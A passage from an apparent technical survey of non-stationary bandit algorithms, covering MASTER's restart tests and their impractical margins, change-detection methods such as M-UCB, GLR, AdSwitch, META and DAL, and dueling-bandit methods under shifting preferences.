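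| Copy length | Chance per slot | Expected copies | Regret per copy, √(KL) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1 | 1 | 111 | 111 |
| 1,024 | 1/2 | 2 | 55 | 111 |
| 256 | 1/4 | 4 | 28 | 111 |
| 64 | 1/8 | 8 | 14 | 111 |
| 16 | 1/16 | 16 | 7 | 111 |

The copies of all 13 lengths together incur regret of at most about 1,440, which is 13 times that of the longest copy. This factor, log₂ n + 1, is one of the logarithms in the final bound.

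The same probabilities also limit the loss from an arm that improves unnoticed. Suppose an arm becomes better than the current choice by d. A fresh copy needs about L = K/d² rounds to find it. Each slot of length L gets a copy with probability √(L/n), so the learner waits about √(n/L) slots, or √(nL) rounds, and loses d in each round. The total loss is about √(Kn), whatever d is. For n = 4,096 and three arms, the learner takes about 220 rounds to find an improvement of 0.5 and about 1,100 to find one of 0.1, but loses about 111 in both cases.

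### The two tests

MASTER discards its data and restarts with a block of one round when either of two tests fires. Wei and Luo number the tests, but the names "surplus test" and "shortfall test" describe what they compare.

The *surplus test* runs whenever a copy's slot ends. It compares the average reward during the slot with the lowest optimistic estimate so far in the block. In a stationary problem, every optimistic estimate is at least as high as the best arm's average reward, so no copy can average much more than the lowest estimate. Suppose short answers satisfy 70% of users and the lowest estimate has fallen to 0.74. List answers then improve from 0.4 to 0.95. The long copy has already ruled lists out and seldom tries them, but a fresh copy tries every style, settles on lists and averages perhaps 0.9, which is far enough above 0.74 to show that the best arm has changed.

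In every round, the *shortfall test* compares the average optimistic estimate since the start of the block with the average reward over the same rounds. In a stationary problem, the difference shrinks roughly like √(K/t) after t rounds. If short answers drop from 0.7 to 0.3, the rewards fall at once while the estimates stay high for a while, so the difference grows.

Both tests need a margin for chance. For a copy of L rounds, the surplus test fires when the difference is at least 9ρ̂(L), and after t rounds of the block the shortfall test fires when it is at least 3ρ̂(t). Here

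ρ̂(L) = 6 · (log₂ T + 1) · ln(T/δ) · ρ(L),

and δ is the allowed probability of error.

### Why MASTER doesn't need S or V

The schedule and the tests do not use S or V, which appear only in the proof. The proof cuts each block into pieces in which the rewards drift by at most ρ evaluated at the piece's length.

1. On each piece, the base algorithm does nearly as well as on a stationary problem, so a piece of L rounds adds about √(KL) to the regret.
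2. For p pieces in a block of n rounds, these terms add up to at most √(pKn). The schedule adds another √(Kn), up to logarithms.
3. In a stationary problem the tests almost never fire, so the amount of change limits the number of restarts. With S breakpoints, there are at most about S.

The pieces exist only in the analysis, so we can choose the division that gives the smaller bound. Cutting at the breakpoints gives √((S+1)KT). Cutting where the accumulated drift reaches ρ gives √(KT) + (KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3). One run of the algorithm therefore satisfies both bounds up to logarithmic factors, and these bounds match the best rates for a learner given S or V.

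Methods that test for changes in the rewards themselves had already reached such rates for ordinary K-armed bandits in 2019. Wei and Luo showed how to get them from almost any stationary learner, including ones for linear models and reinforcement learning, without redesigning the learner.

### Tests that cannot fire

*Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) shows in a few lines that the margins are too large for the tests to work at any realistic horizon.

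1. Rewards and estimates lie between 0 and 1, so neither test can ever measure a difference larger than 1.
2. Wei and Luo require ρ(L) to be at least 1/√L, and the longest useful copy has T rounds. The surplus margin is therefore at least 54 · (log₂ T + 1) · ln(T/δ) / √T.
3. Since δ is below 1, ln(T/δ) is larger than ln T. Even with ln T in its place, the margin is above 1 until T reaches about 1.24 billion.

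At 10,000 rounds the surplus margin is at least 71, but the quantity it applies to cannot exceed 1. A service with 10,000 questions a month would need more than 10,000 years to reach 1.24 billion rounds, and the true threshold is higher. It is nearly 7 billion with δ = 1/T, and Gerogiannis and colleagues put it at 143 billion with Wei and Luo's own ρ for two arms.

The theorem states the limit of 1.24 billion rounds for the two tests together, but it comes from the surplus test. The shortfall test's margin is a third as large, so the same calculation gives about 80 million rounds. This doesn't make the method practical, because 80 million rounds is still out of reach for most uses, and an improved arm that the learner isn't playing causes no shortfall to detect.

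They also put the constants back into the regret bound and find that it exceeds T, the largest possible regret, until T is about 4 × 10¹⁴. Loose constants are common in this field, and a loose bound on sliding-window UCB doesn't change how the algorithm behaves. Loose constants do more harm in MASTER because the margins are part of the algorithm, and a margin of 71 disables its test.

Without working tests, MASTER only starts, pauses and resumes copies of its base algorithm on a random schedule. Gerogiannis and colleagues ran it on problems with five arms and up to 100,000 rounds, with 4,000 runs per setting. In one family of problems, a random number of arms moved by 0.1 to 0.4 at each breakpoint. In the other, the worst arm became the best by a gap of 0.005 to 0.05. Some runs had 10 to 3,163 evenly spaced breakpoints, and others placed the breakpoints at random.

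MASTER's tests never signaled a change in any setting. On the problems with larger changes in the rewards, a method that tests the rewards directly signaled 8.3 changes on average when there were 10, and 69 when there were 101. MASTER's regret was close to that of a learner that restarts with probability 5% in every round, or about once every 20 rounds. The methods that test the rewards directly had much lower regret than MASTER.

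These runs confirm the theorem for the published margins, at horizons where the theorem already rules out any restart. They don't show how the schedule would perform with smaller margins. At 100,000 rounds, the constant would have to be at least 35 times smaller before the surplus test could fire, and much smaller still before it could react to ordinary changes. The proof would not cover a schedule with a constant that small.

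The proof of MASTER's bound is now in doubt. *DARLING* (2026) reports that the proof conditions on certain events and then wrongly treats the schedule's coin flips as if their distribution were unchanged. As far as *DARLING*'s authors know, this error cannot be repaired. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) also treats the published proof as invalid. Neither claim shows that the bound is false. The waiting-time calculation above still explains the design, but it is a heuristic and can't replace the proof. The rates don't depend on MASTER, since Suk and Kpotufe reach them for K-armed bandits with a different algorithm. Like MASTER, *DAL* (2025) wraps any stationary learner, but it uses a separate change detector to decide when to restart.

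### The price of covering several lengths

No single memory length works well for every drift rate, but when the rate is unknown, a few lengths can cover all the possibilities. If each window is four times as long as the last, one of them is always within a factor of two of the best length, and using that window raises the regret bound by at most about 35%. For 10,000 rounds, the five windows 10, 40, 160, 640 and 2,560 would be enough for most purposes.

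Most of the extra regret comes from finding out which memory length fits. Bandit over bandit spends whole blocks on poor windows, and its blocks must be short enough to allow many comparisons, which rules out the long windows that suit slow drift. MASTER gives most rounds to long copies and few to short ones, without trying to identify the best length, since copies of L rounds cover about √(L/n) of the block. In theory this adds only logarithmic factors to the regret, but at 10,000 rounds the factors in the test margins multiply to about 790, before the extra factor of 9 or 3.

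For short horizons, a rough estimate of V is more useful than either method. A guess within a factor of two adds little regret, whereas bandit over bandit more than doubles the regret at V = 1 in the table. Bandit over bandit becomes attractive when V could plausibly be five or 20 times the designer's guess and the run is long enough for at least a few hundred blocks.

Not knowing V can raise regret by more than a logarithmic factor when rewards have little noise. For noise-free rewards, Zhang proves that any single learner has, for some V, a regret that exceeds that of a learner given V by a factor of at least order (T/K)^(1/4), which is about 7.6 for three arms and 10,000 rounds. Only a learner given a small V can safely stop checking the poor arms.

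## Detecting changes and starting afresh

A window or discount factor discards evidence at the same rate whether or not anything has changed. A learner can instead keep every result until it detects a change, then discard everything and start again. If nothing changes, its regret is nearly as low as plain UCB's, apart from the regret added by checking for changes.

### Comparing two halves of a record

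*Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (Cao, Wen and colleagues, 2019) introduces M-UCB, which adds a very simple change detector to UCB1. The learner runs the detector after every play of an arm.

1. Take the arm's last w rewards since the last restart. If there are fewer than w, skip the test.
2. Add up the older half of these rewards and, separately, the newer half.
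3. If the two sums differ by more than a threshold b, discard the data on all arms and restart.

A low detection threshold causes false alarms, after which the learner has to relearn every arm unnecessarily. A high threshold delays the response to real changes, such as a rise in an arm's share of helpful answers from 0.5 to 0.9.

| Threshold b | Chance of a false alarm in one test | Plays after the rise until the expected difference reaches b |
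|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 25 |
| 20 | 0.4% | 50 |
| 30 | about 1 in 70,000 | 75 |
| 45 | below 1 in a billion | never |

The test runs after every play, so the small chance of a false alarm each time adds up. With a threshold of 20, a run of 10,000 tests would probably contain several false alarms. With a threshold of 30, the chance of even one is at most about 14%.

The threshold of 45 comes from Cao and colleagues' formula, b = √(w ln(2KT²)/2), for three arms and 10,000 rounds. It keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole run below 1/T. But each half holds only 100 rewards, so a rise of 0.4 creates an expected difference of at most 40, and the test usually misses it. Their remedy is a longer record,

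w ≈ (4/d²) · (√ln(2KT²) + √ln(2T))²,

where d is the smallest change the designer wants to find. For the jumps of 0.5 in Garivier and Moulines's three-arm simulation, w is 936 and b is about 97, so the learner needs about 195 plays of the changed arm.

### Testing every possible split

The *generalised likelihood-ratio test*, or GLR test, doesn't need w or d. For an arm with n rewards, it considers every way of splitting the record into k older and n − k newer rewards and computes

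k · kl(older average, overall average) + (n − k) · kl(newer average, overall average).

Here kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q)), which is 0 when p = q and grows as p and q move apart. The test signals a change if the largest of these values reaches a threshold. A common threshold in practice is ln(n^(3/2)/δ), where δ sets the tolerance for false alarms. Setting δ = 1/√T gives δ = 0.01 for T = 10,000 rounds.

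For the same rise from 0.5 to 0.9, assume for simplicity that the rewards match their averages exactly. If the arm had 500 results before the rise, the test fires after 41 new ones. With 60 earlier results, it needs 57 new ones. With only 20, it never fires, however many new ones arrive, because 20 results are too weak a reference. The test can therefore miss a change that comes soon after a restart.

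Besson and colleagues combine this test with klUCB. They prove a regret bound of order √(SKT ln T) / d², where d is the size of the smallest breakpoint. The learner does not need to know d, but the bound assumes that breakpoints are well separated. They also study a version that resets only the arm on which the test detects a change. This version keeps good data on the other arms but has a slightly weaker guarantee.

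### Forced exploration

If the mean reward of the arm in use falls from 0.9 to 0.5 after 500 plays, the generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test detects the change after about 31 more rounds, because every round adds a result. The test has no new data on an arm the learner has dropped, so it can't detect a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 there unless the learner still plays that arm sometimes.

M-UCB reserves a fraction f of the rounds for playing every arm. With K arms, each cycle of K/f rounds begins with one play of each arm, and UCB1 chooses in the remaining rounds. With three arms and f = 0.1, a cycle has 30 rounds, so collecting 41 new results from an arm that UCB1 has stopped choosing takes about 1,230 rounds.

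More forced plays shorten this delay but add regret, at most fT. If the detector needs n results to notice a change, the delays after S changes add at most about S · nK/f. These two bounds are equal at f = √(SKn/T), where they total 2√(SKnT). Apart from the factor √n, this is the best rate for S breakpoints, but the designer has to know S to set f.

The guarantee for M-UCB requires some arm to change by at least d at every breakpoint, and enough time between breakpoints to collect w rewards from every arm. In the three-arm simulation, Cao and colleagues' formula gives three forced plays in every 11 rounds, so collecting 936 rewards per arm takes about 10,300 rounds, longer than the whole run. With a million rounds, the required spacing is about 120,000 rounds. The algorithm can still run when these conditions don't hold. In tests that included Yahoo click data, its regret was at least 50%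 lower than the best rival's.

### AdSwitch: checking without knowing S

According to *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2022), AdSwitch (Auer, Gajane and Ortner, 2019) was the first algorithm to reach near-optimal regret without knowing the number of changes. It drops arms that are clearly worse but still checks them at random, and it restarts when it detects a change on any arm.

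1. Let l be 1 plus the number of restarts so far. This stands in for the unknown S.
2. In each round, for each dropped arm and each change size d from a list such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, start a check with probability of about d√(l/(KT)).
3. During a check, play the arm about 1/d² times in a row, which is enough to reveal a rise of size d.

With three arms, 10,000 rounds and no restarts yet, the learner checks a given arm for a rise of 1/2 about every 350 rounds, using four plays, and for a rise of 1/8 about every 1,400 rounds, using 64 plays. It takes longer to find the smaller rise but loses less per round, so in either case it loses a total of about 173 while waiting.

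The checks add limited regret because an arm can become the best only through a rise at least as large as its gap, so smaller rises need no check. A check for a rise of size d therefore adds at most about 1/d to the regret. Since the probability of such a check is proportional to d, each size on the list adds about √(lKT) over the run.

Besson and colleagues note that the 2019 AdSwitch paper reports no simulations and that its detectors were not designed for efficiency. They had to modify the algorithm to run it, and even then could run it only at short horizons.

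### Restarting only when no arm is safe

The detectors above also restart after harmless changes. Suppose the three answer styles satisfy 70%, 60% and 40% of users, and then users become harder to please and all three shares fall by 20 points. The ranking stays the same, but a test on the rewards detects the drop, so the learner restarts and discards a correct ranking.

META, the algorithm of Suk and Kpotufe, tests the differences between arms instead.

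1. Begin an episode with all arms as candidates, and play a random candidate in each round.
2. Estimate how much reward each arm has lost to each other arm over every past stretch. In a round with c candidates, the estimate is c times the reward if the learner played the other arm, and minus c times the reward if it played this one. This is right on average.
3. Drop an arm when its estimated loss over some stretch of n rounds reaches about √(Kn), times a logarithmic factor.
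4. From time to time, start a *replay* of m rounds, in which all arms are candidates again. At s rounds into the episode, the probability of this is 1/√(ms) for each m = 2, 4, 8, ….
5. Keep a master list of the arms that have not failed the test at any time in the episode, including during replays. When the list is empty, start a new episode.

An empty master list corresponds to a significant shift, meaning that every arm has had large regret over some stretch of rounds. Until then, at least one arm has had regret of no more than about √(Kn) over any stretch of n rounds. Relearning the arms after a restart would add about that much regret anyway, so restarting for a smaller change cannot help.

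In an episode of 4,096 rounds, META starts about 16 replays of length 64. With three arms, each replay adds about 14 to the regret, so together they add about 220. Each of the other replay lengths adds about the same total. MASTER balances the regret of its copies in the same way.

META does not need to know S or the number of significant shifts, and its regret bound is of order √((shifts+1)KT) times (ln T)³. At 10,000 rounds, (ln T)³ is about 780. Suk and Kpotufe describe a change to the threshold that reduces this factor to about 36, but the bound for two shifts is still around 11,000 before constants, which is more than the number of rounds. Ignoring harmless changes does help, but the theorem does not show that META performs well at this horizon.

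### DAL and DARLING

*DAL* is designed to perform well in practice. It combines any learner for stationary problems with a change detector, such as the GLR test, and a schedule of forced plays. When the detector signals a change, the learner resets completely. The forced plays become more frequent with each restart, so DAL doesn't need to know S.

If the options are related, DAL needs to monitor only a few of them. In one experiment, each of 100 options is a point in ten dimensions, and its rewards depend on a linear combination of its coordinates. Any change in the combination's weights changes the rewards of at least one of ten well-chosen options, so monitoring those ten is enough.

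The synthetic tests had 50,000 rounds, with about 9, 76 or 660 random changes on average, or a steady drift. They compared DAL with algorithms including MASTER, discounting, sliding windows and scheduled restarts, some of which were given prior knowledge of the changes. DAL had the lowest regret in every test and also performed best on nine real datasets, including processor settings, COVID-19 treatments, stock prices and news clicks. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, the October 2026 follow-up, extends the tests to nine kinds of bandit problem. DAL's advantage narrowed as changes became more frequent, because the detector missed more of them.

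Its regret theorem shows that restarting preserves the rate of the stationary learner, for example √(ST) times the dimension for linear rewards. The theorem assumes that every change moves the average of some probe by at least a fixed amount, and that consecutive changes are far enough apart for the detector to collect results before and after each one. The experiments didn't enforce this spacing.

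Under the theorem's schedule, DAL plays each of its N probes only once every 2√(NT) · (ln T)² rounds before the first restart. For ten probes and 50,000 rounds, the second pass is due after about 165,000 rounds, so it never happens unless there are more than ten restarts. In experiments with a finite set of options, the detector therefore had to rely mainly on the learner's own choices, which DAL also monitors there, although the theorem covers only the forced plays. With three probes and a detector that needs 100 earlier results from each, the theorem allows a change only if the horizon is at least about 43 billion rounds. Unlike MASTER's tests, however, DAL's detector can signal a change long before its guarantee applies.

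The follow-up also measured how many changes the detector misses when it uses only forced plays. These plays must have been much more frequent than the theorem prescribes, since the detector found some changes within 50,000 rounds. On linear problems of that length, it found 5.1 of 9.3 changes on average, after a mean delay of 1,624 rounds. Choosing probes by the strength of their evidence for a change, instead of in a fixed order, raised the average to 6.3 and cut the delay to 1,030 rounds. Regret barely changed, at 3,083 against 3,055, but over a million rounds the same rule reduced it by 13%, from 20,989 to 18,320.

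*DARLING* applies the idea to reinforcement learning, where an action also affects which situation, or *state*, comes next. At regular intervals, the learner spends a whole episode on random actions and uses the results only to test for changes in the rewards and in the probabilities of moving between states. With N states, A actions and H steps per episode, its regret over T episodes is of order √(NAH³ST), up to logarithms, which matches a lower bound in the same paper. Earlier methods that were not given S had regret of order T^(3/4), apart from MASTER, whose proof is in doubt. DARLING requires the changes to be well separated. The random episodes must also reach every state with some minimum probability, because the learner cannot detect a change in a state it never visits.

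### When a missed change hides the next one

In *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points*, Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026) study learning without assuming a minimum size or spacing for the changes. A learner predicts the average of a single stream of numbers and is scored by squared error. It sees every number, so it never has to explore.

Suppose the average is 0.2 for 50 observations, 0.8 for the next 50 and 0.5 after that. If the learner misses the first change, its record of the first 100 observations averages 0.5, the same as the new data, so comparing the two shows no difference. Gafni and colleagues call this *endogenous confounding*, because the learner's own failure to discard old data makes the next change harder to find.

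Their algorithm compares the data before and after every possible split since the last restart, using a threshold that rises slowly as the record grows. It is designed to ignore small changes. A shift of size d that lasts n rounds adds at most about d²n to the squared error, and it stays hard to detect only while d²n is at most of order ln T, so each missed shift adds at most about ln T. With S shifts over T rounds, the total error is of order (S+1) ln T, and they prove that no method can do much better.

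A bandit learner loses more from the same missed changes, because its regret grows with the size d of the change rather than with d². A change of 1/√n that lasts n rounds is barely detectable and adds √n to the regret. The result also does not address arms that the learner isn't playing.

### The price of checking

No detector can avoid this problem, as shown by Theorem 13 of Garivier and Moulines, the trade-off behind the earlier √T lower bound. If a learner would play a poor arm N times when nothing changes, but that arm instead becomes the best by a margin d for about T/N rounds, the regret is of order dT/N, ignoring how much information each reward gives.

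For example, a learner that gives list answers 20 times in 100,000 rounds tries them about once every 5,000 rounds. With a gap of 0.3, those trials add only 6 to the regret. But if lists become the best style by 0.2 for 5,000 rounds, the regret can grow by up to 1,000. For UCB, this is the T / ln T loss from the first section. A detector alone doesn't reduce it, because it gets no new data on the arm.

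The theorem covers cases where a neglected arm's reward rises and only playing that arm would reveal it. If all arms change at the same time, playing any one of them reveals every change, and if rewards can only fall, a neglected arm cannot improve. Besson and colleagues cite methods for each case that need no forced plays and can have logarithmic regret.

Zhang works out the exact trade-off, up to constants, for a simple family of problems without noise. Arm 1 always pays 1/2, and the other K−1 arms pay 1/2 − g. At an unknown time, one of them may rise to 1/2 + g for good. The learner knows all this, and a single play of the improved arm reveals the change. If its regret must stay below r when nothing changes, the smallest worst-case regret it can guarantee after a change is of order

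g√((K−1)T) + g²(K−1)T / (r + g(K−1)),

or gT if that is smaller. For three arms, 10,000 rounds and g = 0.25, this gives the following figures without constants.

| Regret allowed if nothing changes | Worst-case regret with one change |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 260 |
| 10 | 150 |
| 35 | 71 |
| 100 | 48 |

The first few checks are by far the most valuable, and once the allowance reaches about g√((K−1)T), here 35, more checking helps little. A learner achieves these rates if it plays a random other arm with a fixed small probability and switches permanently when it finds an improvement. The rates are the same if the improvement is temporary. Detection is perfect here, so all of the loss comes from the need to check other arms.

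### Choosing between detection and a window

Detection works best when changes are few, large and far apart. If the rewards of three answer styles never change, a learner that must try each style once every 30 rounds gives about 7% of its answers in the two worse styles, plus those from UCB's own exploration, which becomes rare. In the earlier example, a learner with a window of 7,434 rounds gave a quarter of its answers in the two worse styles indefinitely.

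A window or discounting is better when changes happen faster than a detector can collect evidence of them. In the example with 30-round cycles, a learner needs about 1,230 rounds to detect that a dropped style has risen from 0.5 to 0.9. If styles change every 500 rounds, it detects most changes too late or not at all, whereas a window removes old data without needing to detect a change.

For slow drift, a sliding window set for a known variation budget V achieves the best possible regret rate, while DAL has no regret bound for drift. But a rough calculation suggests that detection can adapt well. If an arm's average moves by σ per play, the older and newer halves of n results differ by about σn/2, and the test triggers a restart when n³σ² is of order ln T. The learner therefore restarts about every (ln T)^(1/3) / σ^(2/3) plays. This interval depends on σ in the same way as the best window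 length, but the designer does not need to know σ.

The experiments in the October 2026 paper agree with this. They compared DAL, which detects changes, with WeightUCB, a discounting method given the true variation, on problems whose hidden parameters moved randomly in every round. DAL did better under slow drift in all three types of problem. At the slowest drift, WeightUCB had 7.3 times DAL's regret in one type and 3.4 times in another. With linear rewards, WeightUCB overtook DAL only when the parameters could move by more than about a tenth of the radius of their range in a single round. It also overtook DAL under fast drift in one of the two types with logistic rewards, but in the other its regret stayed 3–4% higher than DAL's.

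A detector can also miss a slow drift entirely. In the earlier example where arm 3 climbs from 0.4 to 0.6 over 10,000 rounds, one forced play every 30 rounds gives only about 333 results, too few for the GLR test to detect the change. Staying with arm 1 would lose 250 in total. If arm 3 kept climbing, the loss per round would keep growing until the test detected the change.

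## Learning from pairwise comparisons that change over time

The methods so far all need a reward for each choice, but people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to rate one. In a *dueling bandit*, the learner chooses two arms in each round and sees only which one wins. It can also choose the same arm twice, but this gives no information, so it makes sense only when the learner has strong evidence that the arm is the best.

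### Two definitions of the best arm

A *preference matrix* lists the probability that each arm beats each other arm. Suppose users' preferences among the three answer styles are as follows, where each row gives one style's chances of winning.

| | Against short | Against detailed | Against lists | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Detailed | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.675 |
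| Lists | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.275 |

Short answers win more than half of their duels against each of the other styles, which makes them the *Condorcet winner*. An arm's *Borda score* is its average chance of beating an opponent drawn at random. Detailed answers have the highest score because they beat lists 90% of the time, so they are the *Borda winner*. (Some papers count the arm itself as a possible opponent. This multiplies every difference between scores by (K−1)/K but doesn't change their order.)

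*Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (2016) reports a test dataset with the same pattern, in which the Borda winner beats every arm except the Condorcet winner with probability close to 1.

Each definition has a weakness. There may be no Condorcet winner, for example if short answers usually beat lists, lists usually beat detailed answers, and detailed answers usually beat short ones. A Borda winner always exists, but which option wins depends on which others are available. If the service in the table stops offering lists, short answers have a Borda score of 0.55 and detailed answers 0.45, so the Borda winner changes even though nobody's preference between the two has changed.

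The definitions agree under the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each option a score and assumes that A beats B with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. The option with the highest score then has the best chance against every opponent. No such scores fit the table. Its 55% and 90% entries correspond to score differences of 0.20 and 2.20, so short answers should score 2.40 higher than lists and beat them 92% of the time, not 55%.

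Each definition has its own regret. *Condorcet regret* in a round is the average of the Condorcet winner's chances of beating each of the two chosen arms, minus 1/2. *Borda regret* is the highest Borda score minus the average score of the two chosen arms. A service that shows two short answers in each of 10,000 rounds has a total Condorcet regret of 0 and a total Borda regret of 1,250. If it shows only detailed answers, its Condorcet regret is 500 and its Borda regret is 0. When preferences change, dynamic regret applies the same formulas to the current round's preference matrix.

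### A dueling UCB with a window

*Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2013) adapts UCB to duels. Its algorithm, RUCB, aims for the Condorcet winner, on the grounds that users prefer it to the Borda winner when they see both. To handle changing preferences, we can modify RUCB to count only the wins from the last τ rounds.

1. For every pair of arms i and j, count how often i beat j in the window, and how often j beat i. Let n be the sum of the two counts.
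2. Compute an upper bound on i's chance of beating j: its share of the n wins plus √(α ln min(t, τ) / n), where α is a constant above 1/2. For a pair with no duels in the window, set the share and the bonus to 1.
3. Put an arm in the pool of possible winners if its upper bounds against all the other arms are at least 1/2. Pick a *candidate* at random from the pool, or from all the arms if the pool is empty.
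4. Pick as *challenger* the arm with the highest upper bound against the candidate. The candidate's bound against itself is 1/2, so it faces itself only if every other arm's bound is lower.
5. Hold the duel, store the result, and delete the entry that is now more than τ rounds old.

The discounted version multiplies every win count by γ each round, including the counts for pairs that were not compared, and then adds 1 to the count for the latest win. The logarithm uses the total weight of all duels.

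Suppose a window of 100 rounds contains 60 duels between short and detailed answers, 20 between short answers and lists, and 20 between detailed answers and lists. Suppose also that the win rates match the preference matrix and α is 0.6.

| Upper bound | Against short | Against detailed | Against lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Detailed | 0.66 | 0.50 | 1.27 |
| Lists | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

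Lists are out of the candidate pool because their bound against detailed answers is below 1/2. If the candidate is short answers, the challenger is lists, with a bound of 0.82. If the candidate is detailed answers, the challenger is short answers, with a bound of 0.76. If lists' win rate against detailed answers stays at 10%, their bound will reach 1/2 and they will return to the pool when only 17 of those 20 duels remain in the window.

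A dueling learner with a sliding window also has to keep relearning which arms are worse. With a window of 10,000 rounds, an arm that loses to the Condorcet winner 55% of the time becomes a challenger whenever the window holds fewer than about 2,200 duels between them. With two such arms, about 44% of duels include a worse arm for as long as the learner runs.

### Why every pair may need fresh results

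A duel updates only one of the K(K−1)/2 pairs of arms, whereas one play of an arm in an ordinary bandit updates its comparison with all the others. With ten arms and a window of 1,000 rounds spread evenly, an ordinary bandit has 100 results for each arm, but a dueling bandit has only about 22 for each pair. With 22 results, chance alone shifts a pair's measured win rate by about 0.11.

While the Condorcet winner stays the same, the learner can confirm it by comparing it only with the other K−1 arms. If another arm begins to beat it, the learner must find the new winner, which may require comparing pairs it has not tried for a long time. Old results between two losing arms are weak evidence of their current strength, and without an assumption such as Bradley-Terry, an arm's wins over one opponent don't predict its wins over another.

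The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) gives a regret bound of order K² + K ln T for RUCB without a window, assuming only that preferences never change and a Condorcet winner exists. The guarantees below for changing preferences are for other algorithms.

### Two bandits that play each other

Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, propose DEX3.S, in which two separate learners each choose one of the two arms to compare. The algorithm keeps no pairwise counts. A learner gets a reward of 1 if its arm wins and 0 if it loses, and updates its weights much as EXP3.S does, including the step that shares a little weight with every arm.

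This works because of a simple identity. Let a and b be the two chosen arms and w the best one. If b stays the same, the first learner would win with probability P(w, b) by playing w, so its regret is P(w, b) − P(a, b). The second learner's regret is P(w, a) − P(b, a). Since P(a, b) and P(b, a) add up to 1, the two regrets add up to

P(w, a) + P(w, b) − 1,

which is exactly twice the Condorcet regret of the round. If both learners have low regret, so does the pair.

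Each learner's rewards also change because the other learner changes its choices, even when the users' preferences are fixed. EXP3.S makes no statistical assumptions about rewards, so its guarantee still holds. A pair of UCB learners would not have this guarantee.

With S breakpoints in the preference matrix, DEX3.S has regret of order √((S+1)KT), up to logarithms. With a variation budget V, defined as in the reward case but using the largest change in any matrix entry, the rate is (KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3). Saha and Gupta prove matching lower bounds. The rates are therefore the same as when the learner sees rewards, even though it sees only the winner of each duel and there are many more pairs than arms.

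The designer has to know S or V to set the learning rate. With three arms, 100,000 rounds and no breakpoints, each learner picks an arm at random in about 1.1% of rounds. If the designer doesn't know S and keeps this setting, the regret bound grows in proportion to the number of stretches between breakpoints instead of its square root. With nine stretches, the bound is about 4,900 instead of 1,600, ignoring constants and logarithms.

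In simulations with ten arms, the win probabilities changed by random steps at evenly spaced times. The regret of DEX3.S grew as predicted but was only slightly lower than that of REX3, an older algorithm without a guarantee for changing preferences. Each result averages only ten runs, so this small difference is weak evidence that weight sharing helps much in practice.

### Detecting changes in duels

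In *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2022) use an algorithm that restarts after it detects a change. They also study *weak regret*, which counts only the regret of the better of the two chosen arms. This measure suits a service that shows two answers side by side to users who ignore the worse one.

Under weak regret, checking other arms adds no regret as long as one of the two chosen arms is the Condorcet winner. The Beat the Winner Reset algorithm uses this property.

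1. Pick a random arm as the *incumbent* and put the others in a queue.
2. Let the incumbent duel the arm at the front of the queue until one of them has a set number of wins.
3. The arm that gets there first becomes or stays the incumbent, and the other goes to the back of the queue.
4. Raise the required number of wins after every contest that the incumbent wins. If the challenger wins, return to the starting number.

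If the Condorcet winner's smallest margin over any other arm is 0.1, meaning that it wins 60% of its duels against the closest arm, the first contest requires 67 wins and the tenth contest of an unbroken run requires 168. A new best arm that beats the incumbent 60% of the time then needs about 280 rounds to replace it after reaching the front of the queue.

The algorithm needs neither S nor T, but the number of wins it requires depends on the smallest margin, which a designer is also unlikely to know. The regret bound is 21K(S+1) ln(K+T) divided by the square of that margin. For three arms, one breakpoint, 100,000 rounds and a margin of 0.1, this is about 145,000, more than the number of rounds. Being able to compare the best arm with others without adding weak regret doesn't improve the worst case, since Kolpaczki and colleagues prove a lower bound of order √((S+1)KT) for weak regret when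 the margins can be arbitrarily small.

Monitored Dueling Bandits is designed for ordinary Condorcet regret, also called *strong regret*. It runs any stationary dueling algorithm and reserves some rounds for testing every pair in turn. It keeps a separate record for each pair and compares the older and newer halves of that record, as M-UCB does. Its regret bound is that of the stationary algorithm plus a term of order K√((S+1)T) / d, up to logarithms, where d is the smallest change to be detected. The factor is K instead of √K because the algorithm monitors all K(K−1)/2 pairs.

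In one experiment, the preferences among five arms changed every 50,000 rounds over a million rounds, and at least one probability moved by 0.6 each time. The recommended settings give a record of 416 results per pair and spend 13% of the rounds on tests, so filling all ten records takes about 32,000 rounds. The theorem requires at least twice that many rounds between changes, so it doesn't cover this experiment. The method still had lower regret than DEX3.S and the stationary algorithm on its own. Changes this large are easy to detect, so the result provides little evidence about how the method would handle gradual shifts in taste.

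DETECT, a version for weak regret, monitors fewer pairs than Monitored Dueling Bandits. It first runs a stationary algorithm for a fixed time to find a likely Condorcet winner, then compares only that arm with each of the others. These comparisons are enough to detect when the arm is no longer the winner, because some other arm must then beat it more than half the time. DETECT also does not react to changes between losing arms, which would trigger a needless restart in Monitored Dueling Bandits. But if the stationary algorithm picks the wrong arm, every round of the checking phase can add regret.

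### When the number of changes is unknown

*ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) gives the first algorithm whose Condorcet regret grows at a near-optimal rate in T and S when the learner doesn't know S. Its regret bound depends only on changes of the Condorcet winner. In one example, arm 1 always beats arms 2 and 3 in 55% of duels, while arms 2 and 3 take turns beating each other with certainty. The preference matrix changes every round, but none of these changes count toward the bound because arm 1 is always the Condorcet winner.

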